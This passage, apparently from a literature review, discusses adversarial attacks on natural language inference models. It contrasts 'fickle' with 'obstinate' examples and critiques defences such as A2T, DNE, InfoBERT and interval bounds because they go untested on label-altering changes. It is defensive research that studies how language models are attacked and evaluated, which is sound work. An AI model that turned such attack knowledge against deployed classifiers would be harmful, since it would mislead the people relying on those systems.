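Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. A "fickle" example keeps the correct label but changes the model's prediction, as the attacks on SNLI and MultiNLI are meant to do. An "obstinate" example changes the correct label but not the model's prediction. In experiments on NLI and on recognising paraphrases, they found that standard adversarial training against fickle examples can make a model more vulnerable to obstinate ones.

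Their remedy uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some inputs similar internal vectors and others dissimilar ones. The model can then learn to represent "kid" and "child" similarly in a sentence, but not "kid" and "girl". Attention based on WordNet takes a similar distinction from a dictionary, which marks synonyms and mutually exclusive words differently.

Growth bounds reduce the model's response to every change in a word's vector, even when the change alters the meaning. This may do little harm on long film reviews, but in NLI a single word can decide the label, and mutually exclusive words often have similar vectors. Good results on film reviews are therefore weak evidence that the method would work for NLI.

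After-attack accuracy cannot show whether a defended model still changes its prediction when a single-word change alters the correct label. A model that ignored the hypothesis's wording would keep all its correct answers under attack. Researchers would also need to test each defended model on label-altering changes, such as the contradictions in Breaking NLI. The main SNLI results for A2T, DNE, InfoBERT and interval bounds include no such test.
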